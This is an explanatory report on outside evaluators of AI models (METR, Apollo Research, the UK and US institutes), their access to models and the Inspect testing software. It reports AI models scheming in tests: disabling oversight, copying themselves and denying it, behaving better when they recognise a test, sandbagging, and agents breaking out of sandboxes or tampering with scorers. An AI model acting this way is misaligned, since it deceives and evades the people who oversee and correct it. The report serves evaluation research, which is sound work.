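# Independent evaluators and the testing of AI capabilities outside the labs

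## Who tests AI models from outside the companies that build them?

An outside evaluator is an organisation that tests advanced AI models and does not belong to the company that built them. A few are nonprofits, a few are businesses, and some are government offices. They study how a model behaves when it has a choice and what it can do, especially abilities that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks, helping someone make a weapon, or working for long stretches without supervision. The companies that train the models, known as developers or labs, also run these kinds of tests on their own models. Outside testing started in early 2023 with one small team and two models. By late 2026 it was a familiar step in releasing a major model.

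### What a test looks like

The tasks are often mundane. In one exercise at METR, a nonprofit evaluator, models had to search through a large number of files for relevant information, as TIME reported in *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. This is ordinary office work, but a chatbot that only answers questions cannot do it, because it takes many steps, such as opening a folder, reading files, discarding irrelevant ones and searching again with better words. The evaluator therefore runs the model as an agent, meaning a model that uses tools to act over many steps. The program that supplies the tools and runs the model in a loop is called the scaffold.

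The file search can serve for either of the two main kinds of test. A capability evaluation tests whether the model can find the information when given as much help as possible. A propensity evaluation tests what the model tends to do when it has a choice. For example, one of the files could be a memo announcing that another model will replace this one next week, and the tester would watch whether the agent keeps searching or stops to edit the memo. Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in covert misbehaviour, put OpenAI's o1 through roughly similar scenarios in 2024. Apollo's *A Science of Scheming* describes how the model's goal conflicted with what its operators wanted, and how the testers watched whether it tried to switch off oversight, copy itself elsewhere or alter data, and then whether it denied it when questioned.

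A model can score low on misbehaviour and high on dangerous capabilities. When Apollo tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, the model misbehaved much less often than its predecessors, though Apollo was cautious about this result because Argon often remarked that it might be in a test. Argon also came close to a perfect score on Apollo's tests of the ability to sabotage AI research, and beat the human baselines. A low rate of misbehaviour is no evidence that a model would be harmless if someone asked it to cause harm.

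Capability results depend heavily on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists five methods: better prompts, better settings, extra training on similar tasks, ways around the developer's built-in refusals, and a better scaffold. The institute concedes that it is a long way from being able to claim that it gets as much out of a model as a well-motivated user might. Testers who tune their set-up on the same tasks they later score will get results that are too high, so the institute uses separate tasks for tuning and scoring.

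According to TIME, METR's testers in early 2024 gave a model every advantage they could think of. They reasoned that if it still came nowhere near the dangerous ability being tested, neither it nor a slightly stronger model would reach that ability in real-world use. This argument holds only while models fail by a wide margin. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, already expected METR to become less sure of its assessments as models improved.

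Besides agent tasks, the AI Security Institute uses question sets whose answers a second model marks against an expert's rubric, sessions in which specialists probe a model by hand, and uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a task with the model than with ordinary tools such as internet search. It plans to start with a light round of automated tests, which takes a few days, and to follow up surprising or worrying results with manual work. The fullest round, with teams of experts and perhaps an uplift study, can take several weeks.

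A checkpoint is a version of a model that the developer saved during training. Evaluators often test a late checkpoint instead of the exact model that will be released. For example, Apollo tested a near-final checkpoint of GPT-5.4 in March 2026. A system card is the document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. Many outside evaluators' results reach the public as a short passage in a system card.

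### How outside testing began

Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022 after three years as a researcher. She told TIME that a neutral third party should be developing evaluations. She also said she had been one of the company's more openly critical employees and would be more effective arguing for safety from outside. Her project began as ARC Evals, within the safety nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and became a separate organisation, METR, in December 2023.

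The first entry in METR's list of evaluation reports, dated 17 March 2023, covers the team's tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. At the time, the team was concerned with whether a model could keep itself running by earning money, buying computing power, copying itself and spreading across the internet. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 described the model as ineffective at this. A year later, Barnes and her colleagues still believed that no model on the market could do it, but she found it hard to be confident that none would be able to within the next five years.

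In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR called its early work on GPT-4 and Claude "informal pilots" and asked readers not to regard either model as audited. OpenAI had written in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that it was committed to independent auditing of its technologies, and some people took METR for the auditor. METR's priority was the science of evaluation, and it wanted to design procedures that anyone could run, including governments, labs and other third parties.

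Governments got involved that autumn. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order directing the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, to write guidelines for testing AI. In November, the UK held an AI Safety Summit, where countries including the US and China signed the Bletchley Declaration. The declaration holds developers of the most powerful systems responsible for those systems' safety and names testing as one way to ensure it. The UK's AI Safety Institute dates its work from that month. The United States set up an institute of the same name inside NIST. Biden's order did not directly mention such a body, but Christina Knight told Lawfare that the US institute was "born because of" the order.

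### METR and Apollo Research

METR is a nonprofit funded by donations. It had 20 employees in early 2024, and its staff list now includes 25 technical and seven operations staff, besides its leadership and policy staff. It specialises in testing what AI agents can do autonomously on a computer, from suggesting small code edits to carrying out AI research with no human involved. Barnes told TIME that METR chose this focus because testing for autonomy takes less specialised expertise than testing for, say, biological weapons, and because a model that could act fully independently might be impossible to simply turn off. More recently, METR has also studied whether agents take actions that no human intended, and whether anyone would notice.

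METR's donors include the Audacious Project, which gave it its first institutional-scale funding, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR takes no money from AI companies and declines gifts from employees of the leading labs, but it uses a large amount of free model access from the companies. It lists 15 evaluation reports, the latest on Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. It produced 12 of them through partnerships with developers and the other three, on Chinese models from DeepSeek and the Qwen family, without any company involvement.

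Apollo Research, by contrast, which started in mid-2023, left the charity that had sponsored it in January 2026 and became a public benefit corporation, a business that may make profits but binds itself to a stated public purpose. Apollo Research (2026) attributed the change to growing demand for its tests, which it doubted a nonprofit could meet at scale. Investors led by the firm 50Y provided the first round of capital, and philanthropy still funds part of its governance work and research. A separate product arm is building tools to monitor AI coding agents. It is first seeking customers among companies at the frontier of agent development or use, so its customers may well overlap with the labs whose models Apollo assesses. Apollo has reserved two board seats, out of an eventual six or more, for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and who may put the mission first.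 The *Apollo 18-Month Update* (Apollo Research, 2024) gives the organization's age but not its size, though a pilot inside OpenAI that Apollo announced in November 2026 involves six evaluators over four months.

Apollo Research tests models for scheming, which its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) defines as a model covertly subverting its developer in pursuit of goals nobody intended. Apollo looks for both scheming and the abilities it would require. In August 2024, it used 14 tasks to test GPT-4o's self-knowledge and its ability to reason about others' beliefs. The model did well at answering questions but poorly when it had to act as an agent, and Apollo judged it unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming. From January to October 2026, Apollo examined eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind.

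### The government institutes

The British body, the AI Security Institute, is much the larger of the two. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and reports £66 million a year in funding, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing capacity. It tests models before and after release, gives grants to other researchers, and publishes much of its testing software. It was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025. Alongside cyber attacks, its research list still includes how reliably models behave as intended, how to control those that do not, and how AI might influence people's views, which is a broader range than the turn towards crime and national defence that the new name suggests.

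Its American counterpart has changed its name twice. On 3 June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the secretary complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. He told the centre to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to assess the AI systems of America's adversaries. On 29 September 2026 a presidential directive ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to The News International's *Trump's super intelligence rebrand* (2026). The centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The second change looks cosmetic,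 since the opening of the centre's mandate on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page repeats the 2025 wording with "SI" in place of "AI".

The centre's funding and staffing matter more than its name. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. A director appointed in April 2026 lost the job within days, the successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since. The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular models perform, but some of its work continues. NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on its draft guide to measuring uplift. The centre had no basis in statute when the House science committee advanced a bill to give it one,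 as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported in June.

### The specialists

Other groups have a narrower focus than these four. SecureBio, a nonprofit, tests whether models can help with dangerous biology. Irregular, a security company, tests how well they can hack. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, builds open tools for examining how models behave. Goodfire is a company that studies the inner workings of models. It signed an agreement with OpenAI in November 2026, as did METR, Apollo and one other assessor, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Scale AI, which sells testing services to businesses and governments, built a set of 600 chemistry questions with the US centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

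### Why test from outside, and why from inside

A developer that tests its own model has a stake in the result, because a product launch depends on it. The developer also chooses which risks to look for, which may matter more than how strictly it judges the results. The AI Security Institute's first argument for third-party testers is that they can check a company's claims without a stake in the answer and choose the risks themselves. They also bring different methods and knowledge. A government tester can use secret intelligence about what terrorists or hostile states are trying to do, which no lab has to the same degree. If outsiders write the test questions and keep them private, a developer cannot train on them, even by accident.

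Developers also see value in outside testing. OpenAI says in *Strengthening safety with external testing* that it invites outside testers partly to guard against blind spots. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sees outside assessment as a complement to a company's internal tests.

Not everyone thinks this testing is worthwhile. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, warned in TIME of "safetywashing", in which companies could use immature tests to justify carrying on. Evaluators also depend on those companies for access. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes this access as voluntary, and an evaluator who criticises a company might lose it. Barnes agreed with much of this. She would have preferred a halt to ever-larger models until people understood the risks better, but she defended testing as an improvement while there was no halt.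 The British institute considers the science too young to certify any model as safe.

The case for testing inside the labs is mostly practical. The developer has the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so it can train the model further or remove its refusals, which are two of the more powerful forms of elicitation. It has the computing power to run long tests many times. It also knows how it made the model, and may not tell anyone else. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, architecture, computing power and the make-up of its training data from its report on the model, citing competition and safety. Evaluators have gained some of this kind of knowledge by hiring people from the labs. Barnes came from OpenAI, as did the British institute's chief technology officer, and the institute's chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.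 But a recruit's knowledge of one lab's methods goes out of date, and it does not cover the particular model being tested.

Developers also have more time than outside evaluators. They can test a model from its first checkpoints and watch how their own staff use it for months before release. Until recently, outsiders often saw only the final checkpoint, shortly before the public did, as Apollo Research complains in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Their tests came too late to prevent any harm the model had already done inside the company.

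## What access do outside evaluators get before a model is released?

An outside evaluator needs three things from a developer: access to the model, information about it, such as its training data and the results of the company's own tests, and time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats the three separately because a company can provide a lot of one and little of another.

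A lot of one kind of access rarely makes up for a lack of another. Background documents are of little use to a team with no time to read them. A backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, is very hard to find by questioning the model, even for a tester who has the whole training dataset. However, a closer view of the model's workings can partly make up for a lack of time, because the tester needs fewer runs to get a precise result.

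### Access to the model

With black-box access, testers can send the model inputs and read its outputs but cannot see the computation in between. The developer may still give them more than the public gets, such as several checkpoints and the chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before it answers). It may also switch off the classifiers, which are separate programs that screen questions and answers for dangerous content, or supply a helpful-only model, which is trained to answer every request, however harmful. Testers can grade a helpful-only model's explanation of how to grow a pathogen, whereas an ordinary model's refusal would not show whether it could have explained this.

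Grey-box access adds some of the model's inner workings. Testers may be able to fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data) or see how the classifiers rated each message. They may also see log-probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities the model computes for possible next tokens (words or parts of words) before it picks one. A black-box tester sees only the token it picks. Suppose a model would give a particular dangerous answer once in a thousand tries. A tester who asks a hundred times will miss it about nine times in ten. A tester with log-probabilities can calculate that rate by adding them up across the answer's tokens, without waiting for the model to give the answer, but only if the tester already has its wording in mind.

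White-box access gives testers full access to the model. They can read and change its activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it works. They can also see its gradients, which show how the output would shift if those numbers changed slightly, and retrain the model towards any objective they choose. A developer can provide this access without handing over the weights, either through an interface to its own servers or by having testers work on site.

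### Information and time

Charnock and colleagues sort the information into four kinds: the training data, the set-up in which customers will use the model, the developer's own test results, and the safeguards. Each helps a tester interpret a score. If a model fails a question about viruses, it may lack the knowledge, or its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) may forbid the subject. A tester who has the system prompt can better tell which explanation is right.

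A developer can disclose very little or nearly everything. OpenAI once assured METR that its findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This took OpenAI almost no effort and revealed no secrets, but METR had no way to check it. With full transcripts of the internal tests, an outsider could see whether a low score came from a weak model or a poor test.

The EU's Code of Practice treats 20 working days as adequate for most tests, but the outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. According to Charnock and colleagues, three weeks or less is usually enough to run existing tests and find obvious problems, but not to design new tests, build a scaffold that suits the model or repeat failed runs. The AI Security Institute estimated in 2024 that its lightest round of automated tests took one to two weeks, including checking the results and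 writing them up, so a tester with one week may not finish even that. If testers have longer access, the developer may keep changing the model in the meantime, and the version they examined may be out of date by launch day.

### What each level of access can support

Charnock and colleagues combine the three into access levels, AL1 to AL3, which they hope will give companies, evaluators and policymakers a shared vocabulary.

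AL1 is black-box access, including to helpful-only versions and the chain of thought, with basic information about the model. A tester at this level can establish that a model has a dangerous ability by getting the model to show it, and can find obvious holes in the safeguards. A clean result supports only basic assurance, because the tester has tried few prompts, and better prompts or some extra training might still bring the ability out. Charnock and colleagues think AL1 may suit minor updates and models that pose little risk.

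AL2 adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities, the classifiers' responses and a detailed description of how the developer ran its own tests. The tester can train the model on the kind of task that causes concern and see how good it gets. With this access, the tester can estimate the upper limit of the model's ability much more confidently and test its safeguards harder. The tester still cannot look at the activations, and so cannot settle whether the model is hiding something. This level is meant for models significantly more capable than their predecessors.

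AL3 consists of white-box access, a detailed breakdown of the training data, and the developer's full test reports and transcripts. A tester can look inside the model for signs of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test) and check the company's published results against its raw records. These should be the most accurate evaluations available, although finding no signs of sandbagging doesn't prove there is none. They were still hypothetical when the paper appeared in January 2026. No outside evaluator had tried white-box testing on a closed model, so the evidence that it works comes from open models.

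Charnock and colleagues describe AL1 testers as too rushed to design or repeat tests, yet they give AL1 the same minimum of 20 working days as AL2. They worked from public documents, and some companies may privately give more access than they disclose. They conclude that developers could offer AL2 today.

### A test from start to finish

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes what the company gave the outside testers of GPT-5, covering most stages of a typical pre-deployment test.

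OpenAI's outside assessors first sign non-disclosure agreements so that the company can share confidential information with them. Their contracts also give OpenAI a say in what they publish.

The developer next gives the evaluator a secure connection to the model, but not normally a copy of it. The evaluator's software sends prompts to the developer's computers, where the model runs. This protects the weights, but a developer that kept the test questions could later train on them. OpenAI therefore offered GPT-5 testers who needed it "zero-data retention", a promise not to store what they sent. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI said this is not always possible with an unreleased model.

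The GPT-5 testers worked on early checkpoints, and OpenAI gave them some of its own results to show where it was seeing improvement. Testers in cybersecurity and biology ran the model with and without its safeguards. The run without safeguards shows what the model can do, and comparing the two runs shows how much the safeguards hold back. Separately, a panel of specialists tried their own biological scenarios on a helpful-only model and scored how much its guidance would help a novice and someone with their expertise.

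Several organisations could also read the model's chain of thought. Evaluators cannot tell from a wrong answer alone whether the model lacked the knowledge or failed deliberately, and sometimes the chain of thought is the only evidence that the failure was deliberate.

Interim findings are most useful to a developer before launch, while it can still act on them. The AI Security Institute gives the example of a company that strengthens its safeguards after hearing which attacks got through. The last step is to summarize the findings in the system card. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it shows evaluators its summaries before release but has the final say on what goes into the card. METR and Irregular also published their own longer reports on GPT-5.

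### Is black-box access enough?

All the model access that OpenAI described for GPT-5 was black-box under the 2026 taxonomy by Charnock and colleagues. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that such access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. Casper also co-wrote the taxonomy, which repeats much of that argument.

Evaluators who can only prompt a model can test only a tiny fraction of its possible inputs, and what they find depends on how good their prompts are. These black-box methods have also proved unreliable at finding backdoors and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals). Evaluators with access to the model's internals can search more directly, for example by altering its internal state and checking whether a suppressed ability appears. Researchers have used these methods on open models to find harmful behaviour that prompting missed. Internal access matters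 most when a black-box test finds no dangerous abilities and the developer wants to use that result to justify releasing the model.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) gives a newer reason for deeper access: models now often recognise a test and may behave better because of it. In a joint experiment, Apollo and OpenAI removed passages from the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model in which it speculated that it was in a test, and its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. A tester with ordinary black-box access cannot edit a model's reasoning. Reading the reasoning is not enough either, because a model may recognise a test without saying so. When Anthropic studied the activations of its Mythos Preview model, it found signs of unspoken test recognition at a rate of 6.5%. An outside tester with only the text would have seen only the recognition that the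 model put in writing, which occurred at a rate of 0.8%.

Apollo wants outside evaluators to get the same kinds of access that the developer's own testers used, unless the developer can show that the evaluators do not need it. This would benefit Apollo's business, but the Mythos figures come from Anthropic.

Developers have reasons to limit access. By default, OpenAI gives outsiders models that are ready for the public, and it gives deeper access only where a safety question requires it. Charnock and colleagues describe what a company might fear. Log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design, and someone with activations and gradients might be able to reconstruct some of the weights. A dishonest tester could use a helpful-only model to help with a cyberattack, and a tester who works for several labs might unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. The developer's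 staff also have to set up and supervise the access, and a long test can delay a launch.

The same researchers think that leaks are unlikely and that companies can manage the risk. They suggest temporary accounts, logs of everything a tester does, and supervised rooms for reading sensitive documents, all of which other industries already use. Their argument is persuasive for grey-box access, since OpenAI gave some outsiders log-probabilities and fine-tuning as early as 2023, but more speculative for white-box access, because nobody had tried it on a closed model. Precautions against theft also take up staff time, which adds to a company's costs. Standard terms and a single contact person at the developer would save some of that time, but probably not all.

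### How METR protects what it learns

A developer also has to trust the evaluator to keep information confidential. METR has published its confidentiality measures as they stood in February 2026. It sorts information into six levels, from public to "internally siloed", and labels its documents and chat channels by level. When a developer gives METR an unreleased model, the staff choose an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". They use it even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is, and they call the developer the "playful-panda lab". Only the researchers on that evaluation can run the model or read its outputs. They also work in a copy of METR's analysis code that colleagues outside the project cannot open.

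Much of the policy concerns accidental leaks. METR's staff learn that a calendar entry can show up on the screen outside a meeting room, and that betting on a public forecasting site can reveal inside knowledge. Even a truthful denial gives something away, because if staff confirmed that they had no access to one company's new model, a listener could start working out whose model they did have. New employees practise with a colleague who asks them awkward questions, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses.

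METR's technical controls are more conventional. Staff log in with physical security keys or similar devices, and METR's computers run only approved programs. METR tests and audits its security at least once a year and gets ongoing advice from outside experts. It also has a Type I certificate for SOC 2, a common security standard, which means that an auditor examined the design of the controls at one point in time, not how well they worked over several months.

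Secrecy limits what everyone else can learn, because the people who have seen the newest models are the least free to talk about them. METR tells its staff to base comments about AI companies only on public information and to avoid sweeping remarks, such as saying that no lab is close to a certain ability.

### The voluntary agreements with governments

Developers also voluntarily give the British and American institutes early access. The leading labs have let Britain's AI Security Institute test models before release since the institute's early days. In the United States, the centre now called CAISI announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. It has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI*.

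Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently give the centre versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies can take part.

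In June 2026 President Trump added another route, a voluntary scheme under Executive Order 14409. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". According to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft, agencies build a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks and set a threshold. A developer may ask whether its model crosses the threshold and, if it does, may give the government up to 30 days with it before a first release to "trusted partners". The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing. *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists protections during the 30 days covering confidentiality, cybersecurity,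 insider risk and intellectual property, much the same worries that Charnock and colleagues describe.

Thirty days is roughly the 20 working days that the EU considers adequate, so on paper this is generous. It is hard to say more because officials completed the detailed framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also criticises the design, because the director of the National Security Agency both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside check, and because there are no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, which have the expertise and take no money from developers.

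Labs' participation has also depended on persuasion. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that in June the White House was urging Meta to submit its models, as OpenAI and Google did. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in late September Meta joined OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Nvidia in signing a White House accord on voluntary safety practices.

The British arrangement turned out to depend on the US government. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. An official said the aim was to secure American systems first. Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 only to a set of American organisations and had not given it to the institute.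 The administration dropped the request within weeks, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The institute still missed at least one major model, and it had no right to insist on access because the arrangement was voluntary.

### How the developers compare

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey asked companies how long and how deeply outsiders had tested their models before release. xAI said it had commissioned no outside testing for dangerous abilities. OpenAI said the longest outside test of o3 ran for more than two weeks. It also said evaluators could use helpful-only models or base models (which haven't had the later training that makes a model refuse requests) and could send more queries than ordinary customers, up to a cap.

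The Chinese developer Zhipu AI reported the longest access, more than three weeks, with the safety filters off and no limit on queries. But it also wrote that it intended to share its model with evaluators, whom it declined to name, so it may have been describing a plan rather than access it had already given. Neither company ticked the form's options for fine-tuning or direct access to activations or weights, and all the outside testing they reported was black-box.

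Access has since improved in some cases and worsened in others. xAI now has its agreement with the US centre. Apollo had only three days with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 2026, though its evaluators are to spend four months inside the company. It is hard to predict from the developer alone how much access a particular evaluator will get for a particular model.

### Testing without an agreement

Evaluators can test a model without permission once it has been released. For a closed model, an ordinary paid account is enough, and OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders may publish such results without its approval. However, the public version has all its safeguards on, which can hide what the model can do, and query limits may leave testers with too few runs for a reliable figure. Customers also already have access to the model by the time testers find any danger.

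Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, allow much more access. An evaluator can run the model on its own computers, train it to stop refusing requests, read its activations and test it for as long as it likes. The test questions don't reach the developer, and the model doesn't change during testing. METR's evaluations of DeepSeek and Qwen models show that an outside evaluator can work this way. The evaluator has AL3 access to the model, but it knows only what the developer has published about the training data and internal tests.

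Even when a model's weights are free to download, few organisations other than the big labs have the equipment and skill to run some of the tests. Before OpenAI released its open-weight models, gpt-oss, it wanted to find out whether an attacker could train them to a dangerous level in biology or hacking. Because so few outsiders could run that experiment, OpenAI did the training itself and asked outsiders to review the method over several weeks. It changed the procedure in response to their comments. The review had to come before the release to be of much use, since a developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

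## What software do outside evaluators run their tests on?

METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) all build their tests on Inspect, software that AISI published in May 2024. Anyone can download it, read its code and change it.

A tester can question a chatbot with almost no software, by typing in questions and reading the answers, but testing an agent takes far more. In one AISI exercise, nine models attempted 71 hacking puzzles ten times each, for a total of 6,390 runs. Many of the transcripts (the full records of what an agent wrote and did) were over 10,000 words long, according to *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*. Each run needs its own sandbox, an isolated computer environment, because the agent writes commands that nobody has checked. The software also has to handle the different request formats that different companies' models accept,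 and it has to record each run so that other people can check the results.

Evaluators used to write much of this software themselves. AISI's *Inspect Cyber* describes teams that often rewrote the set-up code for every new set of hacking tests. AISI hoped that shared software would help governments, companies and academics work together. In AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024), the institute's chair admitted not knowing how common it was for governments to release open-source software.

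### The parts of Inspect

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can repair small programs, and collects 20 broken ones. One should find the median of a list, the middle value once the numbers are in order, but it doesn't sort the list first. Given 3, 1, 2, it returns 1 instead of 2. The code below is the whole test except for the file of broken programs and the lines that load Inspect.

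```python
@scorer(metrics=[accuracy(), stderr()])
def program_works():
    async def score(state, target):
        await sandbox().write_file("check.py", state.metadata["check"])
        run = await sandbox().exec(["python", "check.py"])
        return Score(value=CORRECT if run.success else INCORRECT)
    return score

@task
def repair():
    return Task(
        dataset=json_dataset("broken_programs.json"),
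        solver=react(tools=[bash()]),
        scorer=program_works(),
        sandbox="docker",
        message_limit=30,
    )
```

The dataset contains the problems, which Inspect calls samples. A sample holds the instruction to the model, any files the agent needs and usually a target answer. Many different repairs to a program can be correct, so these samples have no target. Each one instead has a hidden check, a short script that tests the repaired program on several other lists.

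The solver is the part that produces an answer. For a plain question, it can be a single call to the model. Here it is `react`, an agent that comes with Inspect. The model reasons, uses a tool, sees the result and repeats this until it submits an answer. AISI's *Inspect* documentation explains how to use a commercial coding agent instead, such as Claude Code or Codex. The limit of 30 messages stops an agent that keeps repeating steps without making progress.

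This agent has one tool, `bash`, which runs commands on a Linux computer. Inspect also has tools for running Python, editing text, searching the web and operating a desktop.

The sandbox here is a Docker container, an isolated environment on the evaluator's computer. Inspect creates a new one for each sample, so whatever the agent does to one program cannot affect the next. The model runs outside the container, usually on the developer's servers. Inspect passes the model's commands into the container and returns the output to the model.

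In this example, Inspect writes the container's configuration and leaves the network off. But AISI's *Sandboxing* guide warns that evaluators who supply a custom configuration have to switch the network off themselves, because Docker gives containers internet access by default. Agents can also break out of containers. When AISI told advanced models to escape from containers that had common configuration mistakes, the models frequently succeeded. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that its models' activity had gone beyond the intended boundaries of hacking tests at two outside testers.

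Once the agent submits, the scorer copies the hidden check into the container and runs it. The agent has never seen the check, so it gains nothing by writing a program that always returns 2. It could still tamper with the copy of Python that runs the check. Other tests use simpler scorers, which look for a particular word or number in the answer. A second model can mark free-form answers. In one of Inspect's standard scorers, the model under test marks its own answers by default, so careful evaluators specify a different one.

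### One run and its score

The evaluator starts the test with a one-line command that names the task and the model. Inspect can connect to more than 20 providers, so to test another company's model, the evaluator changes the model name and supplies an access key.

In a successful run on the median program, the agent might list the files, open the program and run it on 3, 1, 2. It would then notice that nothing sorts the list, add a line to do so, run the program again, get 2 and submit. The hidden check would pass, and the sample would score 1.

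If the agent repairs 15 of the 20 programs, Inspect reports an accuracy of 0.75 and a standard error of about 0.099. The standard error estimates how much the score would typically vary if the evaluator had happened to pick 20 other programs of the same kind. For pass-or-fail scores with accuracy *p* on *n* samples, it works out as

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / (*n* − 1)) = √(0.75 × 0.25 / 19) ≈ 0.099.

AISI's *Scoring Metrics* guide recommends the Wilson interval as the margin of error for scores like these, which works better with few samples and never goes below 0% or above 100%. Here the 95% interval runs from 53% to 89%. A second model that repaired 17 programs might be better, but this test could not show it.

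The evaluator could run each program ten times, but the 200 results would not be independent, because an agent that fails on a program once is likely to fail on it again. By default, Inspect averages the ten results for each program and calculates the standard error from the 20 averages. More attempts make each average more precise, but the evaluator would have to add programs to learn how the agent does on programs in general.

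Inspect can also combine repeated attempts in other ways, which can give very different scores. An agent with an even chance of success on each attempt will succeed at least once in five attempts 97% of the time, but all five times only 3% of the time. The first figure is more relevant to an attacker who needs to get in once, and the second to a customer who wants to rely on the agent.

Some runs produce no score, for example because a container crashes or a marking model returns something the scorer cannot read. AISI's *Scoring Policy* guide separates these cases from wrong answers and leaves them out of the accuracy calculation. If two of the agent's five failures were crashed containers, its accuracy would be 15 out of 18, or 83%.

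Inspect keeps a log of the model and settings, each sample's input, output and score, the number of tokens used, and any errors. A colleague can open the log in a viewer and read any run. When an evaluator corrects a score with Inspect's editing function, the log keeps the old value next to the new one and can record who changed it and why, according to AISI's *Log Files* guide. This helps evaluators keep track of their corrections, but it is little protection against dishonesty because the log is an ordinary file that its owner can rewrite.

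### What people have built around Inspect

Many published benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems) come with research code that nobody maintains. Inspect Evals is a collection of such benchmarks, rewritten to run on Inspect. AISI launched it in November 2024 with Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute, starting with dozens of tests (Allaire, *Announcing Inspect Evals*). It now has more than 200, covering subjects such as coding, mathematics, cybersecurity and safeguards. The maintainers write on Manifund's *Inspect Evals* page that evaluators can, for example, run a familiar benchmark to find out whether a new scaffold improves a model's performance, or modify one to study whether models recognise when they are being tested.

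Other additions provide different sandboxes. One computer can run only a limited number of containers, so Meridian Labs' *Inspect Sandboxes* package runs them on cloud services, where many more samples can run at once. Meridian Labs, whose founder JJ Allaire created Inspect, now develops Inspect with AISI. AISI has also written an extension that replaces containers with virtual machines, which are simulated computers with their own operating systems. Virtual machines are generally harder to break out of than containers.

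Inspect changes quickly. AISI's *Changelog* lists version 0.3.287 on 31 October 2026. Among other fixes, that version corrects a bug that, in some set-ups, ended the whole sample when an agent reached a limit, instead of ending only the agent's turn at it. Such a fix could change a score, so evaluators who want others to reproduce their results need to state which version they used.

A serious evaluator needs more than Inspect, and in June 2026 AISI released an engineering playbook that describes the rest of its system. The playbook has five layers:

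- **Evaluate** covers the writing and running of tests, which is Inspect's job.
- **Isolate** covers sandboxes, with stronger containment for riskier work.
- **Connect** is a checkpoint between researchers and the companies whose models they call. It lets the institute audit the calls and control costs.
- **Run** gives each researcher a machine, data and computing power.
- **Scale** covers the use of supercomputers to run the largest open-weight models.

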